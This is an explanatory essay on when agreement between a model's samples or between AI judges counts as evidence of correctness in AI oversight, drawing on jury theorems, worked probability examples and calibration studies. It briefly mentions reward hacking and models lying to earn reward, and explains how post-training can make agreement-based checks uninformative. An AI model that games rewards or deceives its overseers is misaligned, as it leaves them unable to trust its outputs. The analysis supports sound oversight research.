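# When agreement between samples stops being evidence in AI oversight schemes

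## Which oversight methods treat agreement as evidence?

AI oversight means checking what an AI system produces and correcting the system, usually through further training, when the output is wrong or harmful. The simplest check compares an answer with a correct one from an answer key. Overseers without a key often look for agreement instead. They ask a model the same question many times, or have several critics judge one answer, and trust a result more if it recurs. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, describes a key assumption behind current evaluation systems, that consistency among judges or among a model's own samples indicates correctness. Whether it does depends on where the errors come from and how the model became so consistent.

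### From probabilities to answers

A language model generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, assigning a probability to every token that could come next given the text so far. It learns these probabilities in pretraining, a long first phase of predicting the next token across a vast body of text. *SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) illustrates this with two unfinished sentences. After "Lionel Messi is a", a model has probably seen the name often enough to give "footballer" a high probability and "carpenter" a very low one. After "John Smith is a", it has no reason to favour one profession over another, so their probabilities may be nearly equal.

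The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so a model defines a probability distribution over possible responses to each prompt. This distribution is the model's policy, the reinforcement learning term for a rule for choosing actions. In the usual notation, π(y | x) is the probability of output y given prompt x.

To produce a response, software draws a token at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. This is called sampling, and two runs on the same prompt can give different responses. A setting called temperature, T, controls how much they vary. The software raises each token's probability to the power 1/T, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. If two candidate tokens have probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, a temperature of 1 leaves them unchanged, 0.5 turns them into about 0.94 and 0.06, and 2 turns them into about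 0.67 and 0.33. At temperature 0 the software always takes the most likely token, so repeated runs give the same text, apart from the effects of small numerical differences. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a textbook, gives 0.7 to 1.0 as the typical range for voting over samples. How much the responses vary therefore depends partly on the temperature the overseer chooses, and samples at temperature 0 agree because of that setting, whatever the question.

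Two responses can differ in every sentence and still give the same answer. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) split each output into a reasoning path and a final answer. In one of their examples, a cyclist on a 60-mile trip stops after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end, and the problem is to find the distance between the stops. One sampled response subtracts both numbers from 60. Another works out that the second stop came at mile 45, then subtracts 20. Both get 25 miles, so they count as votes for the same answer.

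Numerical answers are easy to match, but matching free-text answers requires deciding when two sentences mean the same thing. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) group two responses together when each implies the other, so "Paris", "It's Paris" and "France's capital Paris" count as one answer. The grouping takes judgement. In one of their cases, the procedure treated 1 October 1998 and 1998 as different answers for the date of a product launch, which was probably too strict.

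Pooling the wordings produces the answer distribution, the probabilities a policy gives to the different final answers to one question. The modal answer is the one with the highest probability. The agreement rate is the share of samples that give the most common answer.

Entropy measures how spread out such a distribution is. For answers with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, it is

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ,

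in bits. Four answers with probabilities (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25) have an entropy of 2 bits, the most that four answers can have. With (0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01) the entropy is about 0.24 bits. Two independent samples match with probability Σ pᵢ², which is 0.25 in the first case and about 0.94 in the second. A policy of the second kind, with almost all its probability on one answer, is a low-entropy policy. Nothing in either formula refers to which answer is correct.

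Entropy depends on whether one computes it over wordings or over answers. A model that uses the three Paris phrasings equally often has about 1.58 bits of entropy over wordings and zero over answers.

### Post-training, and the missing answer key

Developers usually put a pretrained model through post-training, which combines several techniques, before releasing it for general use. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example responses. In learning from preferences, people compare pairs of responses, and developers train a reward model to score responses by how likely people are to prefer them. Reinforcement learning then shifts the language model toward responses with high scores. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, write the goal of this last step as the expected reward minus a penalty that grows as the model moves away from its fine-tuned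 starting point. The third technique, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, uses tasks that a program can check, such as a sum with a known result or code that must run. Each technique makes some outputs more probable and others less so, and Ding notes that the process can concentrate probability on a single answer without making that answer more likely to be right.

Checkable tasks need an answer key, which isn't always available. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) notes that human labelling is expensive, and that reliable labels become hard to get at any price as models reach or pass expert level in more specialised fields. Human opinion is an imperfect substitute. Among the known problems listed in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) are that people can favour responses that flatter them and have difficulty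 evaluating some outputs at all.

Sometimes there are too many outputs for people to score. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) tested ten models on 300 patient records with four scores for each output, or 12,000 in total. A panel of doctors could not produce that many, so three language models did most of the scoring, and the researchers checked and calibrated them against 300 expert scores.

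In other cases the overseer cannot judge the work. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) ranks tasks by how hard they are for a person to supervise. A person can demonstrate the easiest tasks. Some tasks, such as a simulated robot's backflip, are too hard for a person to perform, but the person can recognise when they are done well. In the hardest tasks, the answers have flaws too subtle for the person to notice. For example, AlphaZero plays Go far above human level, so only a player of similar strength could judge one of its moves by looking at it. Agreement is attractive here because an overseer can count votes without understanding the question.

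### What each method compares

Self-consistency voting samples many responses from one model and returns the most common final answer. Wang and colleagues reasoned that a hard problem usually allows several sound routes to its one correct answer, while faulty routes are less likely to reach the same wrong one, so agreement suggests that the reasoning was sound. *Revisiting Self-Consistency from Dynamic Distributional Alignment Perspective on Answer Aggregation* (2025) describes the vote as an estimate, by random sampling, of the model's own answer distribution. Under that description, a larger sample identifies the model's most likely answer more reliably but does not show whether that answer is true.

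Majority-vote pseudo-labels turn the same count into a training signal. *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) samples 64 responses to an unlabeled question, extracts the answers and uses the most common one as the pseudo-label, treating it as correct. A response earns a reward of 1 if it matches the pseudo-label and 0 if it does not. Reinforcement learning on 32 of the responses then makes matching ones more likely. He and colleagues state that this whole family of methods assumes that agreement across samples correlates with correctness.

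Ensembles of reward models compare several scores for one output to guard against reward hacking, in which a policy earns high scores by exploiting a reward model's mistakes. Eisenstein and colleagues combine the scores by a mean, a median, or a mean minus the standard deviation. The last rule penalises disagreement. An output scored 2, 2 and 2 keeps its 2, while one scored 5, 1 and 0, whose mean is also 2, falls below zero. This makes sense if different models err in different ways, since their scores should then differ when an output exploits one model's mistake. Critics, which are models that look for faults in an output, can serve the same purpose. In *Vibe Coding on Trial* (2026), a committee of models reviews database code and accepts it only when every member approves.

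Evaluators who rely on a panel of model judges treat a shared verdict as close to impartial. Companies and researchers often have one strong language model grade the outputs of others, but a single judge has biases, including a preference for its own writing. In *Replacing Judges with Juries*, Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024) therefore use three smaller models from three companies. Each model scores an output on its own. The panel then takes the majority verdict when outputs are graded right or wrong, and the average when they are scored from one to five.

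In debate, two models argue before a judge. In the version by Irving and colleagues, both models state an answer and then take turns making short statements. The judge then picks a winner, and one side's gain is the other's loss. For example, when asked where to go on holiday, one debater proposes Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The exchange ends when one side sees no further statement that would change the judge's mind. This is a form of agreement, and it counts as evidence because the side that stopped objecting would have gained by exposing a flaw. The inference assumes that lying is harder than refuting a lie, which Irving and colleagues call an empirical claim. The judge may be a person or a weaker model, and some of the protocols in *Humans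 Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) also pool the votes of several judges, which adds a second kind of agreement.

Consistency checks compare a model's answers with one another. To find invented facts, Manakul and colleagues repeat a request to a model and look for contradictions between its responses. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) compares answers to related questions. A forecaster that gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup, for example, must give it at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage. If it doesn't, at least one of the two forecasts is wrong, but the check doesn't show which.

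Fluri and colleagues suggest that such tests might also expose lies, assuming that a model can stay consistent more easily when it tells the truth. *How to Catch an AI Liar* (2023) defines a lie as a false statement that a model outputs despite demonstrably "knowing" the truth. A single contradiction proves that a model has made a mistake, but a model can pass every check and still be wrong throughout.

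### Choosing an answer, trusting it, rewarding it

Overseers use agreement to choose an answer, to estimate how far to trust it, and to reward it in training. These uses are easy to confuse because the same count of votes can serve all three. Wang and colleagues introduced voting to choose answers, and in the same paper they proposed low agreement as a sign that a model does not know the answer and suggested that voted answers could become better training data.

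The second use has spread widely. Ding lists systems that use the agreement rate as a measure of confidence to decide whether to pass a question to a more expensive model, how many more samples to draw, or whether to answer at all. In medicine, *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* recommends the entropy measure of Farquhar and colleagues as a safety gate that lets clinicians treat an answer as more trustworthy when samples agree in meaning.

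A method can be good at choosing answers without showing how much to trust each one. Suppose a model answers 100 questions, gives the same answer to each question in every sample, and is right on 90 of them. Voting returns 90 correct answers, which may be all that a user wants, but the agreement rate can't help the user tell which answers to trust because it is 100% for right and wrong answers alike. Another model might be right on only 40 questions, with agreement near 90% on those and near 30% on the rest. It is a poor source of answers, but its agreement rate would show an overseer fairly well which ones to keep.

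Unlike voting, rewarding agreement changes the policy whose agreement the overseer measures. Suppose a policy gives a wrong answer to some question in 60% of samples and the right one in 40%. A vote over enough samples will almost always return the wrong answer. If training rewards samples for matching the majority, it rewards that wrong answer, and the policy learns to give it more often. The overseer then measures higher agreement, although nobody has learned anything new about the question.

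### A model that always gives the same answer

The problem is clearest in a model that answers "B" to every multiple-choice question. Forty samples will all be B whether the correct option is B or C, so the overseer can learn from their agreement that the model's answer is fixed, but not whether it is right.

According to Ding, a real model can end up in this position on a particular question because of memorised shortcuts, widespread misconceptions or a habit of favouring an option for its place in the list. The model may also be certain because it knows the answer. Farquhar and colleagues use the word confabulation only for wrong answers that are arbitrary, meaning that they change with the random seed. In one of their examples, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes names the right protein variant and sometimes a neighbouring one. Repeated sampling can expose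 that kind of error. It doesn't help with an error that a model learned from faulty data and repeats every time, or with a lie that the model tells in pursuit of a reward, and Farquhar and colleagues do not claim that their method covers these.

*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes two ways a majority vote can go wrong, and a larger sample helps with only one. A small sample can happen to produce a majority that differs from the policy's modal answer, and more samples make this rarer. But when the modal answer is itself wrong, more samples make the vote settle on it more firmly. This matters even if the policy sometimes gives other answers. If a policy gives one answer with probability 0.97, ten samples will all give that answer about 74% of the time, whether or not it is right.

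## When does agreement tell us anything about the truth?

To work out what ten matching samples are worth, an overseer needs to know how often samples agree when the answer is right and how often they agree when it is wrong. The likelihood ratio of agreement compares the two:

L = P(agreement | the answer is right) / P(agreement | the answer is wrong).

By Bayes' rule, seeing samples agree multiplies the odds that their answer is right by L, the rate of agreement on questions the model gets right divided by the rate on questions it gets wrong. Suppose a model is right on 70% of questions of some kind, so the odds start at 7 to 3. If its samples agree on 80% of the questions it gets right and 20% of those it gets wrong, L is 4 and the odds become 28 to 3, or about 90% confidence. If its samples agree on 95% of both, L is 1 and confidence stays at 70%.

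### Condorcet's jury

The classical case for trusting agreement is the Marquis de Condorcet's jury theorem, published in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives a modern statement of it. A group votes between two options, one of which is correct. Each voter picks the correct option with the same probability p > 1/2, independently of the others. The probability that the majority is right then rises with the size of the group (counting only odd sizes, to avoid ties) and approaches 1.

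Suppose voters choose independently between two answers, and each is right with probability 0.6. The majority is then right 68% of the time with 5 voters, 75% with 11, and about 98% with 101. Adding voters helps only if each is more likely to be right than wrong. If each is right with probability 0.4, the majority of 101 voters is right only about 2% of the time.

A reader of the verdict wants to reason in the other direction, from the votes to the truth. For this, Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, use a formula in which the likelihood ratio of v "guilty" votes out of n is

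L = (p / (1 − p))^(2v − n).

The exponent is the margin between the two sides, so a unanimous vote is no stronger evidence than a split vote with the same margin. With p = 0.6, votes of 5 to 0 and 53 to 48 both have a ratio of 1.5⁵, or about 7.6. The ratio has no upper limit, so enough unanimous jurors can justify any degree of confidence short of certainty.

### Jurors who all see the same evidence

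Dietrich and List find that conclusion hard to believe. They imagine that the wind blows an innocent person's hair to a crime scene. Every juror hears about the hair and finds it compelling. Calling more jurors won't help, because they will hear about the same hair.

Condorcet's independence premise would fit jurors who each gathered separate evidence about the crime. In a courtroom, the facts produce one body of evidence, and all the jurors respond to it. Suppose an onlooker knows that the defendant is guilty and learns that the first ten jurors voted "not guilty". The onlooker will infer that the evidence is misleading and expect the eleventh juror to get it wrong too. If the votes were independent given the truth, the first ten would not help the onlooker predict the eleventh.

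In Dietrich and List's model, jurors vote independently once the evidence is fixed. Any body of evidence has an ideal reading, which is the verdict that the best possible interpreter would reach without knowing the truth. Jurors are competent if each matches this reading with probability above 1/2. As a jury of competent jurors grows, its majority becomes almost certain to match the ideal reading, but its probability of being correct converges to the probability that the evidence is not misleading. Shared evidence therefore lowers the accuracy that a jury approaches as it grows. In earlier models, which allowed for opinion leaders and schools of thought among the jurors, large juries still approached certainty, only more slowly, unless the votes were too highly correlated.

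Shared evidence also limits what unanimity can prove. Suppose the evidence points to the truth in 90% of cases, for guilty and innocent defendants alike, the prior probability of guilt is 50%, and each juror matches the ideal reading of the evidence with probability 0.7. If twelve jurors all vote "guilty", the probability of guilt is 99.996% in Condorcet's model (with p = 0.7) but 90.0% in the shared-evidence model. In the shared-evidence model, the likelihood ratio can never exceed 0.9/0.1, or 9, so if a court requires 95% certainty to convict, no number of unanimous jurors is enough.

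This ceiling comes from a version of the model in which jurors interpret every body of evidence equally well. If jurors tended to split over misleading evidence and agree over sound evidence, the size of the majority would help indicate which kind they had seen, and a unanimous verdict could be stronger evidence than the ceiling allows.

### Echoes and newspapers

The same problem arises for a novice who must choose between disagreeing experts and is tempted to side with the larger camp. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how much a camp's size should count if it consists of a guru and followers who believe whatever the guru believes. Each follower is exactly as reliable as the guru, since they hold the same opinions, but once the novice has heard from the guru, hearing from a follower should not change the novice's view.

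Goldman shows why by splitting the likelihood ratio in two. Write H for the hypothesis, and X and Y for the facts that experts X and Y believe it. Then

P(X and Y | H) / P(X and Y | not H) = [P(X | H) / P(X | not H)] × [P(Y | X and H) / P(Y | X and not H)].

A blind follower believes H whenever X does, so the last factor is 1 and Y adds nothing. The factor is also 1 if Y follows X only 40% of the time, provided that Y does so equally often whether X is right or wrong. Goldman calls such a believer a "non-discriminating reflector".

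If Y depends only partly on X, Y's agreement still adds some evidence. Suppose X believes 80% of true hypotheses and 20% of false ones, so X's belief has a likelihood ratio of 4. If Y agrees with X 90% of the time when X is right and 60% of the time when X is wrong, Y's agreement multiplies that ratio by 1.5, bringing it to 6. If Y were fully independent and as reliable as X, the ratio would be 16. Y can make up some of the difference by running a separate experiment, or by examining X's reasons and being prepared to reject them.

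The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that, without evidence to the contrary, a novice may assume that experts' opinions are independent of one another, and so give weight to the number who agree. Goldman disagreed, because people who work in the same field often share influences. It seems safer not to assume independence for language models either, since they can share training data and methods.

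The philosopher Jennifer Lackey went further than Goldman's allowance for partial dependence and rejected the principle that completely dependent opinions add nothing. Barnett, in *Belief Dependence*, defends the principle against her with the case of Chad, a student who copies Beth's answer in a logic exam. If Chad copies blindly, his answer adds no evidence for anyone who has seen Beth's. Suppose instead that Beth is right five times in six, and that Chad checks her answer before copying it and would catch half of her mistakes. His agreement then raises confidence in her answer from 83% to 91%. Barnett accepts this but argues that Chad's opinion is then no longer completely dependent, because nobody could be sure beforehand that he would agree. If we can predict with certainty that two people will agree, their shared opinion is no stronger evidence than the opinion of one of them.

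Agreement can add no evidence even when nobody has copied anyone. Barnett imagines millions of people who tell the sex of a chicken from its strut, using a method that is 90% reliable and that nobody ever misapplies. If they all judge the same chicken to be male, we should be 90% confident that it is, just as we would be after hearing from one of them, even if they each discovered the method separately. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar point about secret ballots, which stop voters from influencing one another but leave them exposed to the same evidence, concepts and distractions.

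Unpredictable answers don't necessarily provide new evidence either. In another of Barnett's cases, Chad rolls a die, writes the opposite of Beth's answer if he gets a six, and copies her answer otherwise. His answers vary and are right more often than not, but anyone who already knows Beth's answer learns only whether he rolled a six. Similarly, random sampling can make a model's outputs vary without adding any information about the question.

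Half a century before Goldman, Wittgenstein (1953), in *Philosophical Investigations*, considered someone who checks his memory of a train's departure time by picturing the page of the timetable. If he cannot test the picture, it cannot confirm the memory. Wittgenstein compares him to a man who buys several copies of the morning paper to assure himself that its contents are true. For Wittgenstein, a real check means "appealing to something independent". The extra copies would reveal a smudged digit in one of them, but not a mistake in the reporting.

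### Samples from one policy

Repeated samples from a language model resemble those newspapers. When a model receives the same prompt in five separate runs, no run affects another, so the samples are independent once the question and the model's weights (the numbers, set by training, that determine its probabilities) are fixed. The probability that all five samples give answer a is the probability that a single sample gives a, raised to the fifth power.

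Condorcet's argument needs a different kind of independence, which is independence given only the correct answer. Suppose an overseer knows that the correct option is C and sees four samples answer B. The overseer learns that this policy tends to answer B to this question, and so expects a fifth B, just as the onlooker reasoned about the eleventh juror. The question and the weights are everything the samples have in common, like the jurors' shared body of evidence, so a larger sample identifies the modal answer but cannot test whether it is correct.

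Choosing more carefully what to hold fixed rarely rescues Condorcet's theorem, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains why. Votes are independent only if all their common causes are held fixed, but some of those causes are misleading, and voters who face them are more likely to be wrong than right. For a language model, fixing the question and the weights makes the samples independent, but on some questions the most likely answer is wrong. Over many questions, the model may be right more often than not, but then its errors come in clusters.

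Agreement between samples is evidence that an answer is right whenever the policy tends to put more probability on its most likely answer when that answer is right than when it is wrong. The larger this difference is, the stronger the evidence.

### A worked example

Suppose a model knows the answers to 70% of the questions an overseer might ask. On each question it knows, it gives the right answer with probability 0.9. On each of the others, it never gives the right answer, and it gives one particular wrong answer with probability 0.4. It spreads the rest of its probability so thinly over other wrong answers that five samples almost never agree on any of them. We'll call this the spread-out policy.

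The overseer draws five samples and they all match. This happens with probability 0.9⁵, or 0.590, on a known question and 0.4⁵, or 0.0102, on an unknown one, so the likelihood ratio is about 58. The odds that the question is known rise from 7/3 to about 135, and the overseer's confidence rises from 70% to 99.3%.

Now suppose that further training concentrates the policy. The right answer is still its most likely answer on 70% of questions, and it now gives that answer with probability 0.99. On the other 30%, it gives its most likely wrong answer with probability 0.95. Five samples match with probability 0.951 on the first group and 0.774 on the second. The ratio is now 1.23, so five matching samples raise confidence in the answer only from 70% to 74%.

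The expected results for 1,000 questions, with five samples each, are as follows.

| | Spread-out policy | Concentrated policy |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of a single sample | 63% | 69% |
| Questions on which all five samples match | 416 | 898 |
| Right answers among these | 413 | 666 |
| Wrong answers among these | 3 | 232 |
| Likelihood ratio of five matching samples | 58 | 1.23 |
| Confidence after five matching samples | 99.3% | 74% |

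The model's single-sample accuracy, the usual measure of improvement, has risen by six points, and its samples agree on more than twice as many questions as before. But the number of unanimous mistakes has also risen, from 3 to 232, and the overseer would not learn this from either the accuracy score or the agreement rate.

Disagreement between samples is still somewhat useful, though the overseer seldom sees it. The concentrated policy's samples disagree on 102 questions, and the policy can answer only 34 of those correctly, so a split vote is a reason to check.

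To make up the loss by drawing more samples, the overseer would need about 98 unanimous samples to get as much evidence as five provided before, because each matching sample multiplies the ratio by only 0.99/0.95, or about 1.04. Even when the model has learned the answer, 98 samples will all match only 37% of the time. With that many samples, the overseer would do better to count the dissenting ones, expecting about one if the model has learned the answer and about five if it hasn't.

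That works only because the example sets concentration at 0.99 for every known question and 0.95 for every unknown one. A real model's concentration would vary from question to question, and the two ranges could overlap. If both figures were 0.99, no number of samples would raise confidence above 70%. The model would then resemble Dietrich and List's jury, which agrees as readily on misleading evidence as on sound evidence. The 70% corresponds to the probability that the jury's evidence is not misleading.

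### The effective number of votes

Statisticians often measure the cost of shared errors by asking how many independent votes would be as reliable, on average, as the votes actually cast. Score each vote 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right. Let σ² be the variance of one vote's score across questions, and let r be the error correlation, the correlation between the scores of two different votes. The average score of K votes has variance

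[Kσ² + K(K − 1)rσ²] / K² = σ²[1 + (K − 1)r] / K.

The average of n independent votes would have variance σ²/n. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of votes:

n = K / (1 + (K − 1)r).

If the error correlation r is 0, K votes count as K independent votes, and if r is 1, they count as one. As K grows, the effective number of votes n approaches 1/r, so with an error correlation of 0.5, no panel counts as more than two independent votes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) takes the formula from a 1965 work by the statistician Leslie Kish and applies it to a panel of nine model judges. The formula requires roughly equal correlations between all pairs of voters. A panel of different models may not meet this requirement, but samples from one policy do, because they are interchangeable.

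The spread-out policy is wrong with probability 0.1 on known questions and 1 on unknown ones, or 0.37 overall. Two samples are related only through the question, so their covariance is the variance of the error probability across questions, 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.9², or 0.170. The variance of a single score is 0.37 × 0.63, or 0.233, so the correlation is r = 0.170/0.233, or 0.73. The same calculation gives r = 0.97 for the concentrated policy. Five samples therefore count as 1.28 independent votes before the concentration and 1.03 after it. However many samples are drawn, they can't count as more than 1.37 votes before it or 1.03 after it.

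Five votes from the spread-out policy are worth little more than one, yet their agreement raises confidence to 99.3%. This is possible because r measures only whether samples are wrong together, not whether they give the same wrong answer. When the spread-out policy can't answer a question correctly, all five samples are wrong, but they all give the same wrong answer only about 1% of the time. Agreement was therefore informative even though the errors were strongly correlated. Concentrating the policy cut the effective number of votes by only a fifth, but it cut the likelihood ratio from 58 to 1.23.

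A gain from voting doesn't establish that the correlation between samples' errors is low. With enough samples, voting raises the spread-out policy's accuracy from 63% to 70%, although r is 0.73. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues, 2025), a synthesis of other researchers' results, nevertheless takes the success of self-consistency voting as a sign that this correlation is closer to 0 than to 1. The paper explains why voting helps with reasoning but not with recalling facts by distinguishing gaps in knowledge, which make every sample fail in the same way, from slips in reasoning, which make samples fail differently. Arbuzov and colleagues concede that they have no quantitative way to tell in advance which kind of error a task will produce.

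### Five assumptions behind the inference

An overseer who treats agreement as a sign of truth usually relies on five assumptions, any one of which can fail while the others hold.

Competence is the assumption that the correct answer is more likely than any single wrong one. Suppose tasters, each working alone, try fifteen wines and name the most expensive. They look for richness, but expensive wines in this region taste thin. Each taster names the right wine 2% of the time and each of the other fourteen 7% of the time. Their errors are independent and spread evenly across the wrong wines, but when two tasters agree, they have almost certainly picked a wrong wine.

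Independence given the truth means that, once the correct answer is fixed, one voter's error does not make another's more likely. It fails for observers who read a distant gauge through fog, because on foggy days most of them misread it, each in a different way. A match between them is still good evidence, as it was with the spread-out policy, but they tend to produce no majority on the days when one would be most useful. The hair at the crime scene is more harmful because a jury has only two possible verdicts, so jurors who are wrong together all choose the same wrong verdict.

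Agreement is stronger evidence of the truth when errors are scattered, meaning that wrong votes fall on different answers and rarely match. Suppose pupils do a sum separately, 60% get it right, and the other 40% all forget to carry the same digit. Five pupils are then only 7.6 times as likely to agree on the right answer as on the wrong one. If the mistakes were instead spread evenly over forty different answers, five pupils would be 60⁵, or more than 700 million, times as likely to agree on the right answer as on any particular wrong one.

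The fourth assumption, no selection for agreement, is that nobody trained or chose the voters, or the outputs they judge, to produce agreement. Suppose an editor asks 1,000 historians, separately, for the year of a battle. About 600 give the right year, and the rest split evenly among forty wrong years, so about ten say 1843. If the editor prints only those ten replies, readers see ten competent historians who independently gave the same wrong year.

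Votes respond to content when they follow the substance of a question rather than the order of the options, the format or a habit. If a multiple-choice exam always lists the correct option first, candidates who always tick the first option agree on every question and are always right, so they make no errors that could be correlated or coincide. If the exam lists its four options in random order instead, the candidates agree just as often but are right only about one time in four.

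## What does post-training do to the spread of a model's answers?

A model's agreement is calibrated if the answers it gives in 70% of its samples are right 70% of the time, and likewise at every other level. An overseer can read calibrated agreement as a probability, so 90% agreement puts the odds that the answer is right at 9 to 1, with no need to work out a likelihood ratio. Many base models, which have had only pretraining, come close to this calibration, but post-training often removes it.

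### Measuring calibration of agreement

To test for it, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, draw 50 samples per question at temperature 1 and group them by answer. For maths, a program extracts the final number or formula. For trivia, a second language model groups the responses by meaning. The agreement rate serves as the model's confidence, and the model is counted as correct if its most common answer matches the reference answer. The calibration error is a smoothed average of the gap between confidence and accuracy, so an error of 0.02 means they differ by about two percentage points.

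A low calibration error doesn't make agreement useful. If a model gives its most common answer in 70% of samples on every question and is right on 70% of questions, it is perfectly calibrated. But its agreement is the same on every question, so it can't separate right answers from wrong ones. The spread-out policy in the worked example was badly calibrated, yet its agreement was excellent evidence, because the answers it gave in 90% of samples were always right and the ones it gave in 40% were always wrong.

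### Why next-token training should produce it

Pretraining doesn't aim at calibrated answers. Nakkiran and colleagues explain them as a by-product of the training loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the text that actually followed. Take the questions on which a model puts 70% on its top answer but is right only 60% of the time. If we lump all the other answers together, its average loss on the choice of answer is

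−0.6 ln 0.7 − 0.4 ln 0.3 = 0.696.

Scaling the top answer's probability down to 60% would cut the loss to 0.673. Training should already have made such an easy improvement. The paper proves that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when its loss can't be lowered by this type of adjustment, which reweights every wording of the top answer by an amount that depends only on the confidence.

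The proof doesn't show that training will find these adjustments, and from here the argument is partly conjecture. A model writes one token at a time, so to make Paris-type answers less likely, it has to change the probabilities of its first token, before any answer has appeared. That is feasible if the model can predict from the question alone how its own answers will be distributed, even if it can't identify the correct one. It probably can make that prediction for the capital of France, but for a problem that takes twenty lines of working, it usually can't until the working is done.

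Nakkiran and colleagues therefore predict calibration for base models that answer in a word or a sentence. They make no such prediction for chain-of-thought answers, where the model reasons in writing first, or for models tuned by reinforcement learning, which optimises a reward instead of this loss. To test the mechanism, they trained small add-on modules for five base models to produce each model's own answer distribution without any written reasoning. Where the module did this poorly, mostly for chain-of-thought answers, the calibration error was also larger.

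The theory also applies only to questions that resemble the pretraining data. Nakkiran and colleagues would not be surprised if it failed on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common human misconceptions. An overseer would especially want a warning on questions like these.

### What tuning and reasoning did to it

The experiments numbered more than 650 and covered models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on two sets of maths problems and two of factual questions. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, and the small ones did as well as the large ones. Most of the miscalibration occurred in other cases. These are the calibration errors that Nakkiran and colleagues found for three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3 on a set of mainly competition-level maths problems. The instruction-tuned versions are the post-trained ones.

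| Version and style of answer | 4B | 8B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base, short answer | 0.018 | 0.017 | 0.030 |
| Base, full sentence | 0.017 | 0.031 | 0.024 |
| Base, chain of thought | 0.230 | 0.203 | 0.202 |
| Instruction-tuned, short answer | 0.941 | 0.947 | 0.951 |
| Instruction-tuned, full sentence | 0.490 | 0.507 | 0.504 |
| Instruction-tuned, chain of thought | 0.099 | 0.126 | 0.154 |

A calibration error of 0.95 means that a model nearly always agreed with itself and was almost never right. This is so extreme that a problem with the format of the answers may have contributed. Some Qwen models wrote out their reasoning even when the prompt asked for one word, and the researchers discarded the overlong responses. The full-sentence row seems more reliable. An overconfident model's calibration error can't exceed its error rate, so a calibration error of 0.5 means that these models got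 at least about half the problems wrong, even though their samples mostly agreed.

Chain of thought and tuning tend to skew calibration in opposite directions. Base models that reason before answering are underconfident. On grade-school problems, their most common answer is almost always right, but only a weak plurality of samples agree on it. Instruction-tuned models are more often overconfident, though they too were underconfident on the grade-school problems when they used chain of thought. An overseer can tolerate underconfidence because it only leads to unnecessary checking.

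Nakkiran and colleagues tested which part of post-training harms calibration by comparing three models from one lineage: Mistral-7B, a version with supervised fine-tuning, and that version after direct preference optimisation, which learns from pairs of preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model. The last model was significantly miscalibrated, and the other two were less so. This fits the theory, because supervised fine-tuning uses the same loss as pretraining. However, the comparison covers only one lineage of small models.

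### A benchmark that seems to disagree

Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, tested the kinds of model that the theory gives least reason to trust. They collected 685,000 long responses, ten per prompt, from 12 instruction-tuned and reasoning models. Average lengths ranged from 286 tokens on simple arithmetic to 2,403 on graduate-level science. They conclude that agreement on the final answer was well calibrated across model families, while three other measures, including the model's stated confidence, failed.

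Some of the conflict comes from the scoring. Nakkiran and colleagues score each question once, by its modal answer. Müller and colleagues score every sample by the share of the other nine that agree with it, so a dissenting sample counts as a low-confidence answer. When the majority is usually right, these low-confidence answers are usually wrong, which helps accuracy to rise with confidence. On multiple-choice questions, the scoring guarantees this effect because the models judged each option separately as correct or incorrect. With only two possible verdicts, if the majority is right with probability a, the minority is right with probability 1 − a. Müller and colleagues also summarize their results with the correlation between confidence and accuracy across confidence levels, which could stay high even if unanimous verdicts were right only 85% of the time.

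The benchmark is good evidence that agreement still helps to rank tuned models' answers to science and maths questions, but weaker evidence that an overseer can take the percentages literally, so I would not read it as a refutation. Müller and colleagues warn that a model that keeps repeating the same wrong answer would get a high confidence score, though they saw no sign that this was systematic in their tasks.

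Müller and colleagues also compared training stages by asking up to 20 models to answer multiple-choice questions with a single letter and recording the probability of each letter. In many model families, though not Mistral's, instruction tuning moved nearly all the probability to one letter, whatever the question. Among reasoning models, OpenAI's gpt-oss and Mistral's Magistral showed the same collapse, while DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 kept more of the spread. The researchers suspect that differences in training explain this, but could not test the idea because the companies don't disclose their methods.

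A model can show this collapse and still give different answers across samples, because the probability of the final letter depends on the reasoning before it. Ten chains of thought might each end with 99% on some letter, six of them on B and four on C. Any single run would suggest near certainty, but the ten together put the model's probability of answering B at about 60%.

### How a small reward gap becomes near-certainty

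Learning from preferences concentrates answers for a reason that is visible in its objective. Let π₀ be the policy before this stage, r(y) the reward for output y, and β the weight of the penalty for moving away from π₀. For a given prompt, training looks for the policy π that maximises

Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) ln[π(y) / π₀(y)].

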